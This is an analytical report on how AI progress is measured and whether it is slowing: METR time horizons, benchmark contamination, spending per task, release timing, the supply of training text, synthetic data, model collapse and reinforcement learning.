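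Changing the definition of the horizon can change the apparent pace of progress. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as the people METR timed. On that measure the doubling time is 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so once a model's success curve is close to theirs, a slight improvement moves the point where the curves cross to much longer tasks. Neither doubling time is wrong, but comparing them would suggest an acceleration that did not happen.

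Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons inferred from test scores are growing faster than horizons on real work. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam estimates that the test-based horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. A constant ratio would not distort the measured pace of progress, but Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the one inferred from tests. If that continues, graphs based on tests will overstate progress on real research tasks. The evidence for a growing gap covers only four months at one company, and Naam converted ECI scores into METR-style horizons rather than measuring the test-based horizons directly.

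### Leaked questions and tuning to the test

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. It raises scores without raising ability, so the line on a graph is too steep while contamination spreads, then flattens once the affected models near the maximum score. Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark's style without training it on the questions. According to Stanford HAI, critics accused Meta in 2025 of doing both with Llama 4, and Meta disputed the claims. Stanford HAI also cites research showing that training on Arena-style conversations improves Arena-style results.

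A graph built on few tasks is easier to inflate. In *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, the user shash42 counted only six METR tasks between two and four hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests. METR had published descriptions of the topics, so a developer could have raised a model's measured time horizon by training it on such contests, though this doesn't show that any developer did.

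About 15% of METR's tasks are public. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) checks how much these tasks affect the horizons by recalculating without them. Most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by only 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of that drop came from a few machine-learning tasks in a public set called RE-Bench. On one of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had never succeeded, and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. METR thinks the scores are genuine because Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and because Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other optimisation problems. Even so, these few tasks greatly affect the apparent pace. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, so an increase to 12 hours is 1.3 doublings, while an increase to 7 hours 11 minutes is about half a doubling (assuming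 that Opus 4.5's horizon barely changes on private tasks).

Keeping test questions private does not prevent developers from tuning models to a type of task, which may be why Akhtar and colleagues found no benefit from secrecy. A better check is whether gains carry over to new tests in a different format, or to people's judgements of the work. One entry in METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. That gap is large, but it was measured at one date, and only a rising rejection rate would show that the graphs exaggerate the pace of progress.

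### Spending more on each task

Models often do better when they can work for longer, which costs more. METR says it limits how much text a model may generate on each task but also checks that the limit is high enough. Gains from spending more on each attempt therefore count as progress in the same way as gains from a better model. The WeirdML comparison also includes both kinds of gain, because it compares GPT-4, which has no effort setting, with GPT-5.2 set to "xhigh" effort.

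Rising spending makes the line steeper and can cause a slowdown later. Suppose the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or 3.3 times a year, and one of those doublings comes from spending ten times as much per task each year. When budgets stop growing, 2.3 doublings a year remain, and the doubling time lengthens to about five months. The best achievable score would really rise more slowly, but the models would be improving at the same underlying rate as before.

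METR's main graph doesn't show how much spending contributes to the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 update, raises the possibility that higher spending is lifting the trend temporarily. To find out, evaluators would have to plot each model's score against its cost and compare models at equal cost. In July 2026, Tom Cunningham of METR surveyed measures that account for spending in this way.

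### More frequent releases

Frequent releases make each new model look less impressive. At 14 ECI points a year, an annual release gains 14 points and a release every two and a half months gains about three. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, as Cotra notes, so comparing only those two understates how much models improved in a year. Plotting scores by date instead of version number avoids this problem.

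A graph by date has the opposite bias. If developers improve their models steadily but release them every six months, the best public model is on average three months behind the best internal one, or 3.5 points at that pace. Releasing every two months cuts the average delay to one month, or 1.2 points. Switching to the faster schedule raises the line once, by 2.3 points, and then the slope returns to what it was.

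More releases also mean more chances for a lucky score. If ten models are equally good and each score has a standard error of two points, the highest score will be about three points too high on average. This bias grows slowly as more models are tested, so it cannot explain years of rapid growth, but it can produce a new record even when the models haven't improved.

A graph can show a false plateau when it leaves out models. METR warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, and at one point in 2026 the list had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. A single developer's line may also be flat only because the developer has released little, which is how Stanford HAI explains Meta's flat Arena score since early 2025.

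### Revised scores

Refitting the ECI shifts scores by about a point, which is less than a month of progress at the current rate. Over three months, however, the frontier should gain 3.5 points, so a one-point shift is more than a quarter of the expected rise. The error can go in either direction. It arises only when somebody compares a new score with an old one copied from an earlier version, so taking all the scores from one download avoids it.

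Time-horizon estimates can change too. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12. Estimates for earlier models changed less, so the mistake had made recent growth look slightly too fast.

New task sets raise a similar problem. When METR (2026) introduced its revised tasks in January, it did not rerun the models from before 2023. Joining their old scores to the new ones gave a doubling time of 196 days, the same as before. This agreement offers limited reassurance because both versions used the same early points and many of the same tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks common to both and concludes that the two releases are not independent replications.

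### Error bars at the top of the task suite

When a test scored by percentage becomes too easy, its graph flattens. METR's time estimates can keep rising because its fitted curve can extend beyond the longest task in the suite. But when a model solves nearly every task, few failures remain to show where its limit is, so the error bars widen. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the November pace. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on this suite unreliable.

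Choices in the analysis then also matter more. METR tried several reasonable alternatives for recent models, and most of them shortened the 50% horizon. The last column converts each reduction into time, assuming the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | Months of progress removed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out public tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) | −40% | 2.7 |
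| Use a different success curve | up to −35% | up to 2.2 |
| Correct for noise in human times | about −30%, possibly 0 to −60% | 1.9, possibly 0 to 4.8 |
| Cap task lengths at eight hours | −10% to −15% | 0.5 to 0.8 |

Since these changes mostly affect the newest models, the published line is probably a little too steep at its recent end. But at that pace the horizon doubles six or seven times in two years, and a 40% cut to the final point removes only about a tenth of those doublings. Between two models released a few months apart, the same cut can remove more than half of the growth.

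The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter time horizon when its results improve. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Better results on easy tasks made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon can fall when a model improves on very long tasks, as METR (2026) explains in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*. A drop in one of the two horizons is therefore weak evidence of a decline unless the raw success rates also fell.

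Wide intervals also make it hard to tell where the trend is heading. In a February 2026 post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss fitted four differently shaped trends to METR's data. They fit the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. A recent slowdown or acceleration could therefore go undetected.

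## Is human-written training text running out, and has that slowed models?

A shortage of text is the easiest to put into numbers of the reasons people give for expecting AI progress to slow. Researchers have measured how pretraining improves with more text and estimated how much text exists.

### What a shortage would do to a model

Developers measure pretraining by its loss, the average penalty for a model's predictions on text it has not seen. A lower loss is better. They count text in tokens, the fragments a model predicts, each about 0.8 of an English word. The penalty for one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a loss of 2 means the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 14%.

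In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted a formula that researchers now call the Chinchilla law, after one of the models:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the lowest possible error, set by the unpredictability of language itself. The second term is the error added by having too small a model, and the third is the error added by having too little text.

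The original constants were wrong, because the fitting program stopped before it reached the best fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 of the results off a published graph and fitted them again:

$$L=1.8172+\frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}}+\frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so with a fixed computing budget, a larger model has to train on less text. With these constants, the best balance is around 20 tokens per parameter.

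Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, and its computing budget then grows a hundredfold and later grows a hundredfold again. With enough text, it would increase both parameters and tokens tenfold each time. If it can find only 20 trillion tokens and uses each once, all the extra computation has to go into parameters.

| Computing budget | Ample text: parameters and tokens | Loss | Capped text: parameters | Loss |
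|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion, 20 trillion | 1.878 | 1 trillion | 1.878 |
| 100 | 10 trillion, 200 trillion | 1.844 | 100 trillion | 1.852 |
| 10,000 | 100 trillion, 2,000 trillion | 1.829 | 10,000 trillion | 1.847 |
| No limit | – | 1.817 | – | 1.846 |

On the first hundredfold increase in computation, the developer with capped text still gets about three quarters of the improvement that a developer with ample text gets. On the second hundredfold increase, it gets about a third. No amount of computation will take its loss below 1.846, a level the developer with ample text would reach with about 70 times the starting computation. A text shortage would therefore slow pretraining gradually, over a long stretch of further growth in computing power, rather than stop it on the day the text ran out.

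The size of the effect is much less certain than its shape. The largest models in Hoffmann's experiments had about 16 billion parameters and the largest datasets had 500 billion tokens, so the example extrapolates far beyond them. With 20 trillion tokens, the text term is 0.028 using the constants above, 0.067 using Hoffmann's original constants, and 0.011 using a refit in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026). There is also no established way to convert a few hundredths of loss into ECI points, and post-training can raise test scores without changing the pretraining loss.

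### How much text is left?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known forecast. Its first version estimated the supply of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would be using all of it by 2024. In April 2024, Meta released Llama 3, which it had trained on 15 trillion tokens.

Their 2024 revision gives two reasons for the error. They had assumed that about half of all high-quality text came from books, papers and similar sources, but later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages, which are far more plentiful, could train better models than those sources. That raised the estimate about fivefold. Experiments also showed that developers could use the same text several times, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

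Villalobos and colleagues based the new estimate on the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. Assuming about 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token, and allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated that the index holds 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged 10–40% of this text good enough to train on, or roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens. After accounting for the benefit of training on the same text more than once, they estimated an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

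The largest datasets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4 times a year. The researchers combined that trend with a projection based on computing power, and expected a single training run to use the whole stock of human-written text in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. The date depends partly on how far developers go beyond the Chinchilla balance by training a smaller model on more text, which many do because a smaller model is cheaper to run. If they did this moderately, the text would last until 2027, and if they took it to an extreme, it would have run out in 2025.

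Private messages and closed social networks hold perhaps 2,000 trillion tokens, but using all of this text would postpone the date when human-written text runs out by only a year and a half, and would breach the privacy of the people who wrote it. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to find substitutes, and named AI-written training data as one of the most promising. They did not predict that progress would stop when the text ran out.

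By 2026 the publicly known training datasets were still much smaller than the stock of human-written text. Most of these figures come from Epoch AI's table of training datasets. The figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is from The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, and the last row is from the technical report on *Motif 3* (2026), a Korean-English model.

| Model | Released | Training tokens |
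|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 30 trillion |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 33 trillion |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 trillion |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens are about a ninth of the effective stock, and some may be repeated or written by AI. If the largest datasets grew 2.4-fold a year from that size, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in late 2028, so the forecast could still prove right. But these datasets are no longer growing nearly that fast. The 2024 trend implied about 58 trillion tokens by 2026, and the largest figure in the table dates from April 2025.

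Epoch AI lists one much larger dataset, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Epoch appears to have calculated that figure from the model's estimated training computation, since OpenAI has not published one and the same table lists 23 trillion tokens for a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day.

A shortage of text is only one possible explanation for the flat totals. Developers also have little use for more text unless their computing budget grows. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter notes that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and suggests that better data is the more likely reason. Even if scarcity explained the whole gap between 33 and 58 trillion tokens, it would raise loss by about 0.004 under the formula above. That is roughly an eighth of the reduction from the first hundredfold increase in computing power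 in the example with ample text.

The biggest gap in this evidence is that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the size of their datasets. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149 on the ECI in April 2026, when the record was 162, so the table covers models some way behind the frontier.

In small languages, the text has already run out. *Arkios* (2026), a paper on an English-Nepali model, reports gathering all the public Nepali text that was practical to use. This came to 4.18 billion unique tokens, several thousand times fewer than in the English-heavy datasets above. The paper calls this the binding constraint on the model's Nepali and says a larger model was expected to improve mainly in English. Such a shortage could hold back a model's Nepali for years but barely affect the ECI, since most of the index's benchmarks are in English.

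### Training on the same text again

The estimate of the effective stock depends on how much a model gains from training on the same text repeatedly. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models to measure this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). One model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a same-sized model trained on 178 billion tokens in a single pass.

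They summarised the results by converting repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

$$D'=U+U R^*\left(1-e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

Repeating training text helps less with each pass. The fitted constant for how quickly the benefit shrinks, $R^*$, is about 15. At that value, four passes over the same text are worth one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times as much, and 64 are worth 15.8 times as much. More passes cannot raise this above 16 times.

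This formula can overstate the value of repeating text, because it lets the value of another pass fall to zero but never below. A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen and left most of the affected runs out of their fit.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put the damage back in. The simplest version of their formula is the Chinchilla law, with repeated tokens counted as if they were fresh, plus a penalty of

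$$P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

where *P* is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of extra passes and with the size of the model relative to its text. They then trained the models that a fuller version of this formula and its rivals recommended for the same text and the same computing budget. With 500 million unique tokens and the larger of two budgets, the 2023 formula called for 950 million parameters and seven passes, and theirs for 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Theirs did better, with a perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss) of 17.7 against 19.3.

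*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) has the most detailed measurements so far. A token on its second pass was worth 87–102% of a fresh one. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes when models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten when they trained on 300. In the paper's fitted curves for half a billion unique tokens, the lowest predicted loss came from a model of 164 million parameters after about five passes. Within the tested range, using more computation raised the predicted loss, however it was divided between model size and passes.

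That is a worse outlook than the capped example, in which a bigger model always helped a little, but it applies to one training recipe, and a different recipe can do much better. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited the training text to 200 million tokens but set no limit on computation. With standard settings they got the same result, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then increased weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation, to as much as 30 times its usual strength, and the loss fell steadily as models grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered it further. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination, even with unlimited computation.

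If that saving carried over to frontier models, it would delay a shortage by just under two years at the growth in demand that Villalobos and colleagues assumed. Kim and colleagues' curves predict that it would, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's dataset is about 165,000 times as large as the one in their main experiment. Judging by known dataset sizes, developers working mainly in English may not need such methods yet, because 50 to 200 trillion usable tokens is enough to train at the scale of any model in the table without repeating text.

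### The "scaling wall" reports

In November 2024, many people came to believe that a shortage of text had slowed progress in the most advanced models. On November 9, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some of the company's researchers doubted it was reliably better at tasks such as coding. The article attributed the smaller improvement partly to the dwindling supply of good text. Four days later, Bloomberg reported that Orion had disappointed OpenAI, that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was behind schedule.

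Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another company, told Reuters around the same time that gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to the reports in November by posting "there is no wall". In a talk that December at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Sutskever said that the field had reached "peak data", because there is only one internet.

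A smaller jump than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is weak evidence of a text shortage, because the increase in computation was also smaller. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 68 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as it had for GPT-3. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, put the next increase at about tenfold. Using Besiroglu and colleagues' constants and assuming unlimited text, a 68-fold increase removes just over half of the loss above the floor, and a tenfold increase removes about a third. The missed internal expectations are harder to explain this way, since OpenAI knew how much computation it was using. But the company never published those expectations, so outsiders can't tell how large the shortfall was or whether the target was sensible.

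OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Altman called it a giant, expensive model and warned that it would not crush benchmarks. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and withdrew the model from its API that July.

### GPT-4.5 as a test case

Models that did not use the new reasoning methods are the place to look for a pretraining slowdown in 2024, and their progress sped up. In Epoch AI's data, the best score among these models rose by about 3 points a year up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then by 7.6 points in the eight months to GPT-4.5, or about 11 points a year. The reports that pretraining had hit a wall came out in the middle of this faster period.

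The scores are uncertain enough to leave some doubt about the acceleration. If the true scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 were both at the bottom of their 90% intervals, the two rates would be about equal, at 7 points a year. A slowdown would require an even less likely combination of errors. Dividing the series at June 2024 also makes the later period look slightly faster by comparison, because the earlier period includes the year after GPT-4, when scores were flat.

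GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, 8 points above the latest version of GPT-4o, so the larger pretraining run came with a substantial gain over OpenAI's previous general-purpose model. But GPT-4.5 scored only 1.8 points above Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much cheaper Google model from the same month, and 5 points below OpenAI's own reasoning model o1, released in December. The gain was real but poor value for money. The accounts of disappointment inside OpenAI are therefore consistent with no slowdown in overall progress.

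These scores don't isolate the effect of pretraining on human text. OpenAI said that it had trained GPT-4.5 partly on data derived from smaller models, and reinforcement learning also shaped the models in this series. The two versions of DeepSeek-V3 show how much post-training can matter. The first, released in December 2024, scored 133.1. The March 2025 update used the same pretrained model, changed only the post-training, and scored 137.1. The intervals overlap, but taken at face value the four-point gain is more than half of what the whole non-reasoning frontier gained between June 2024 and GPT-4.5. The ECI can therefore rule out that non-reasoning models stopped improving, but not that pretraining gains weakened and better post-training made up for it.

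Comparing the losses of successive pretrained models, at known sizes and amounts of text, would separate the two. The leading laboratories don't publish those numbers, and their public statements differ. In an OpenAI video of April 2025 about building GPT-4.5, the researcher Daniel Selsam said the company's next large increase in scale would need data efficiency, which means learning more from the same amount of text. That November, Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini project, credited much of Gemini 3's improvement to pretraining and saw "no walls in sight". Sutskever still argued that month that pretraining data is finite and that the field would have to return to looking for new ideas.

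Gemini 3 Pro scored 7 points higher than the Gemini 2.5 Pro version released five months earlier, a faster rise than the frontier's average. But Vinyals credited both pre-training and post-training, and the score doesn't separate their effects. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's main releases on METR's time horizon. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. The second gap between releases was shorter, so the doubling time was slightly over six months in both cases.

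## Can synthetic data and reinforcement learning replace missing human data?

A developer that runs short of human-written text can use text written by models, called synthetic data. It can also use reinforcement learning (RL) to train a model on tasks instead of text, but both methods still depend on people.

### Rewriting, generating and filtering text

The simplest kind of synthetic data is a rewrite. A model restates a web page in another form, such as an encyclopedia article or a set of questions and answers, and the developer trains the next model on both versions. The rewrite adds no facts, but training on several wordings of a fact helps a model learn it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, compared this with plain repetition for its 2025 model Kimi K2. After ten passes over the same text, the model scored 23.8% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. After one pass over each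 of ten different rewrites, it scored 28.9%.

Developers also have models write textbook chapters or worked problems without a source page. This text draws on what the model has learnt, so training on it can pass knowledge from a stronger model to a weaker one. The developer of the strongest model has no better model to copy from, but it can let its own model think for longer or make many attempts, then keep the best results as training data.

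Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, suggests that synthetic data helps more with mathematics than with factual recall. About 40% of its training mix was synthetic, and another 15% was rewritten web pages. It scored 80% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 75% for GPT-4o, its teacher model. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 3%, against 39% for GPT-4o. Synthetic data explains only part of that gap, because Phi-4 is a small model and Microsoft had trained it to decline questions it was likely to get wrong.

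Because models write a lot that is wrong or repetitive, developers filter their output. They can run code to test it, check arithmetic against known answers, and have another model grade prose. People still supply the facts in the source pages, choose the topics, and set the standard for filtering.

### Model collapse

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues gave the best-known warning about synthetic data, in a 2023 preprint and then in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a replacement dataset of the same size by continuing passages from the articles. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. When they kept none of the real articles, perplexity on real text worsened from about 20 to 28. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different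 colours. When they kept 10% of the real articles in every round, the decline was minor.

They called the decline model collapse. It happens because each round samples only part of what the previous model knew, and rare things are the easiest to miss. Suppose a "model" of human height consists of just a mean and a variance. It generates *n* heights, somebody fits a new mean and variance to them, and the process repeats. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate of variance is slightly too low on average, so after *k* rounds

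$$E[\sigma_k^2]=\sigma_0^2\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^k$$

With 100 heights per round, 37% of the original variance remains after 100 rounds. Very tall and very short people disappear from the data well before the 100th round.

Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers don't throw away their old data. They trained small language models on children's stories, and each round they either replaced the dataset with newly generated text or added that text to it. Loss kept rising when they replaced the data, but not when they accumulated it. The reason is easiest to see in a model that only estimates an average. In round *k* the newest batch is 1/*k* of the pool, so its sampling error adds only 1/*k*² as much variance as it would alone.

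| Round | Error variance if new data replaces old | Error variance if data accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

The right-hand column can never pass π²/6, or about 1.645. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of the same form for linear regression.

Accumulating data prevents runaway decline, but synthetic data may still be worse than more human data would have been. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, argues this with a regression model. If a fixed share of the model's data is synthetic, even 1%, the error can level off so that adding more data no longer helps. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser's result, because a bounded error can still be higher than the error from real data alone. Neither analysis includes the filtering that developers rely on. Together they make collapse an unlikely cause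 of a measured slowdown, but progress could still have been faster with more human data.

### How much synthetic text helps

In the largest controlled comparison, a 2025 study, Feiyang Kang and colleagues, many of them at Meta, trained more than 1,000 language models on web text, rewritten web text, newly generated textbook-style text, and mixtures of these. Models trained only on rewritten text learned no faster than models trained on ordinary web text. With a mixture of one third rewritten and two thirds ordinary text, models reached the same loss five to ten times faster at the larger data budgets. Models trained only on textbook-style text had notably higher loss on many kinds of writing. Generating the synthetic text with a model larger than about 8 billion parameters did not reliably help.

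If mixing rewrites with the original text cut the amount of text needed at frontier scale by a factor of five to ten, it would offset 1.8 to 2.6 years of growth in demand at the 2.4-fold yearly rate that Villalobos and colleagues assumed. Almost all of that benefit would come from models learning more from each token. Adding rewrites to a fixed stock of text until they make up a third of the mix enlarges the stock by only half, which offsets less than six months of growth. The experiments used models far smaller than today's best, so the gain at frontier scale could be quite different.

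DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has a commercial interest in the result, reported an even larger gain in 2025. Training on its BeyondWeb dataset of rewritten pages was up to 7.7 times faster than training on open web data. Both studies started from pages written by humans. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, notes that purely synthetic data often does worse than mixtures containing some human data. Synthetic text therefore seems able to extend the supply of human text considerably, but not replace it.

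### Tasks as training data

In RL the model writes its own training data, in the form of attempts at a task, and a check decides which attempts to encourage. In one common method the model makes a group of attempts at each task, and each attempt gets a weight:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if attempt *i* passed and 0 if it failed, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, there is no difference to compare, so the model learns nothing from the task.

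In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed that reinforcement learning can improve a pretrained model's mathematical performance without human-written solutions to copy. It trained the model on problems with checkable answers. The resulting model, R1-Zero, scored 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, up from 15.6% before this training.

People still have to provide suitable tasks. If a model makes 16 attempts at each task and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, it will solve about 15% of the tasks at least once. If the chance is 0.1%, it will solve fewer than 2%. Developers therefore need a steady supply of tasks only slightly beyond what their current model can do. According to Forethought, the start-up Mechanize builds difficult tasks out of real software, and data-labelling companies such as Scale AI have moved from crowd workers to credentialed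 experts. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

RL also starts from a model that learnt from human text, and researchers disagree about how much it adds. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2025) compared models before and after RL. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given enough attempts. RL appeared to make models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach, without adding new ones. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) then trained a model for longer on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt. Short training runs may therefore understate what RL can add.

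### Has the shortage moved to long projects?

A model can practise a ten-minute task millions of times, but some critics of forecasts of rapid AI progress argue that a shortage of data on months-long projects could stall progress for years. They say a model would need to learn from records of complete projects, including false starts, intermediate results and the feedback that changed the plan. The internet has many finished papers and programs but almost no such records. Models can't write realistic ones because they can't yet carry out projects this long. Developers would have to pay people to record their work, perhaps separately for each occupation.

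Reinforcement learning could work without the missing human data, since it needs only a task and a way to check the result. But if each attempt takes ten hours instead of ten minutes, the same machines produce one-sixtieth as many results to learn from in the same time.

Doubling times have shortened as tasks got longer, but they should have lengthened if this shortage already limited the frontier. The longest time horizon rose from 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, though on a different set of tasks. This is strong evidence against a stall on tasks that take hours or a few days. It is little evidence about projects of several months, because six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, nearly forty times the longest horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach that length in mid-2028, so a stall could still come before then.

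Forethought takes on a broader version of the worry. Its essay considers a period in which AI does AI research inside a data centre and each generation helps to build a better one. More text isn't essential to that process, the essay argues, because better algorithms are by definition ways of getting the same ability from less computation and less data. But two other shortages would slow it:

- *Quality.* Developers now improve data largely by drawing on what experts already know. Once AI is better than the best experts, it will have to construct better examples itself.
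- *Coverage.* Models understand current methods partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. A method that AI invented would start with no such literature.

Forethought expects both to lengthen each step of progress, but it still expects each step to be shorter than the last. Suppose successive generations would take 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If missing data makes each of them take 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, and progress still accelerates. Forethought would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long.

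This depends on the penalty staying roughly constant. In the example, each step takes three quarters as long as the last, so a penalty that grew by more than a third with each generation would end the acceleration. The essay gives reasons to expect a constant penalty, such as the fact that every new method starts without a literature, but no measurements. It also points out that data in many areas is already close to the level of top experts, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect of passing that level is probably small. Programming and mathematics, where progress has accelerated most clearly, seem to fit. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck of this kind at Anthropic, although METR's analysis is redacted.

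Forethought is less confident about the period before AI can match human researchers. It says limited text already reduces the gains from pretraining, and that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more internet data, although RL kept up the overall pace. This slowdown is counterfactual, and the essay doesn't measure or estimate it. Forethought adds that data limits could significantly delay the automation of AI research if skills learnt through RL keep transferring poorly to new tasks, because developers would then have to build data for most parts of a researcher's job.

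### Progress on work that is hard to check

If reinforcement learning depends on automatic checks, models should struggle first with open-ended work, which is harder to check that way. Models do perform worse on such work. According to the website AI Productivity, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the structured problems in OpenAI's FrontierScience benchmark and 25% on its open-ended research questions.

Scores from a single date can show that models are worse at open-ended tasks than at checkable ones, but not whether they are improving more slowly at them. Suppose open-ended ability is two years behind ability on checkable tasks. If both improve at the same rate, the gap stays at two years. If open-ended ability improves half as fast, the gap grows by six months every year.

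METR's November 2026 update included one comparison over time, of how well models design AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". None of the evaluations that models designed for Kinniment and colleagues was useful, so a design could evidently clear the bar without being good enough to use.

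These results don't establish the conclusion Faisal (2026) draws from them in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, that AI is improving far more slowly at work nobody can easily verify. They show poor performance and one improvement on a coarse scale, but no measured rate to compare with the 3.6-month doubling time. Faisal also reports that the update has few judgement tasks, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve on them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

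Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026) that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. He presents more evidence in several data series that track harder-to-check work.

| Series | What it measures | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Agreement with experts' scores for over 1,000 arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety | Steady rise for three years; the trend reaches expert level in early 2028 |
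| TasteVal | How efficiently a model chooses AI experiments | Faster improvement from about the start of 2026 |
| Harvey LAB | Share of realistic legal tasks completed | 0% in March 2026, about 16% in November |
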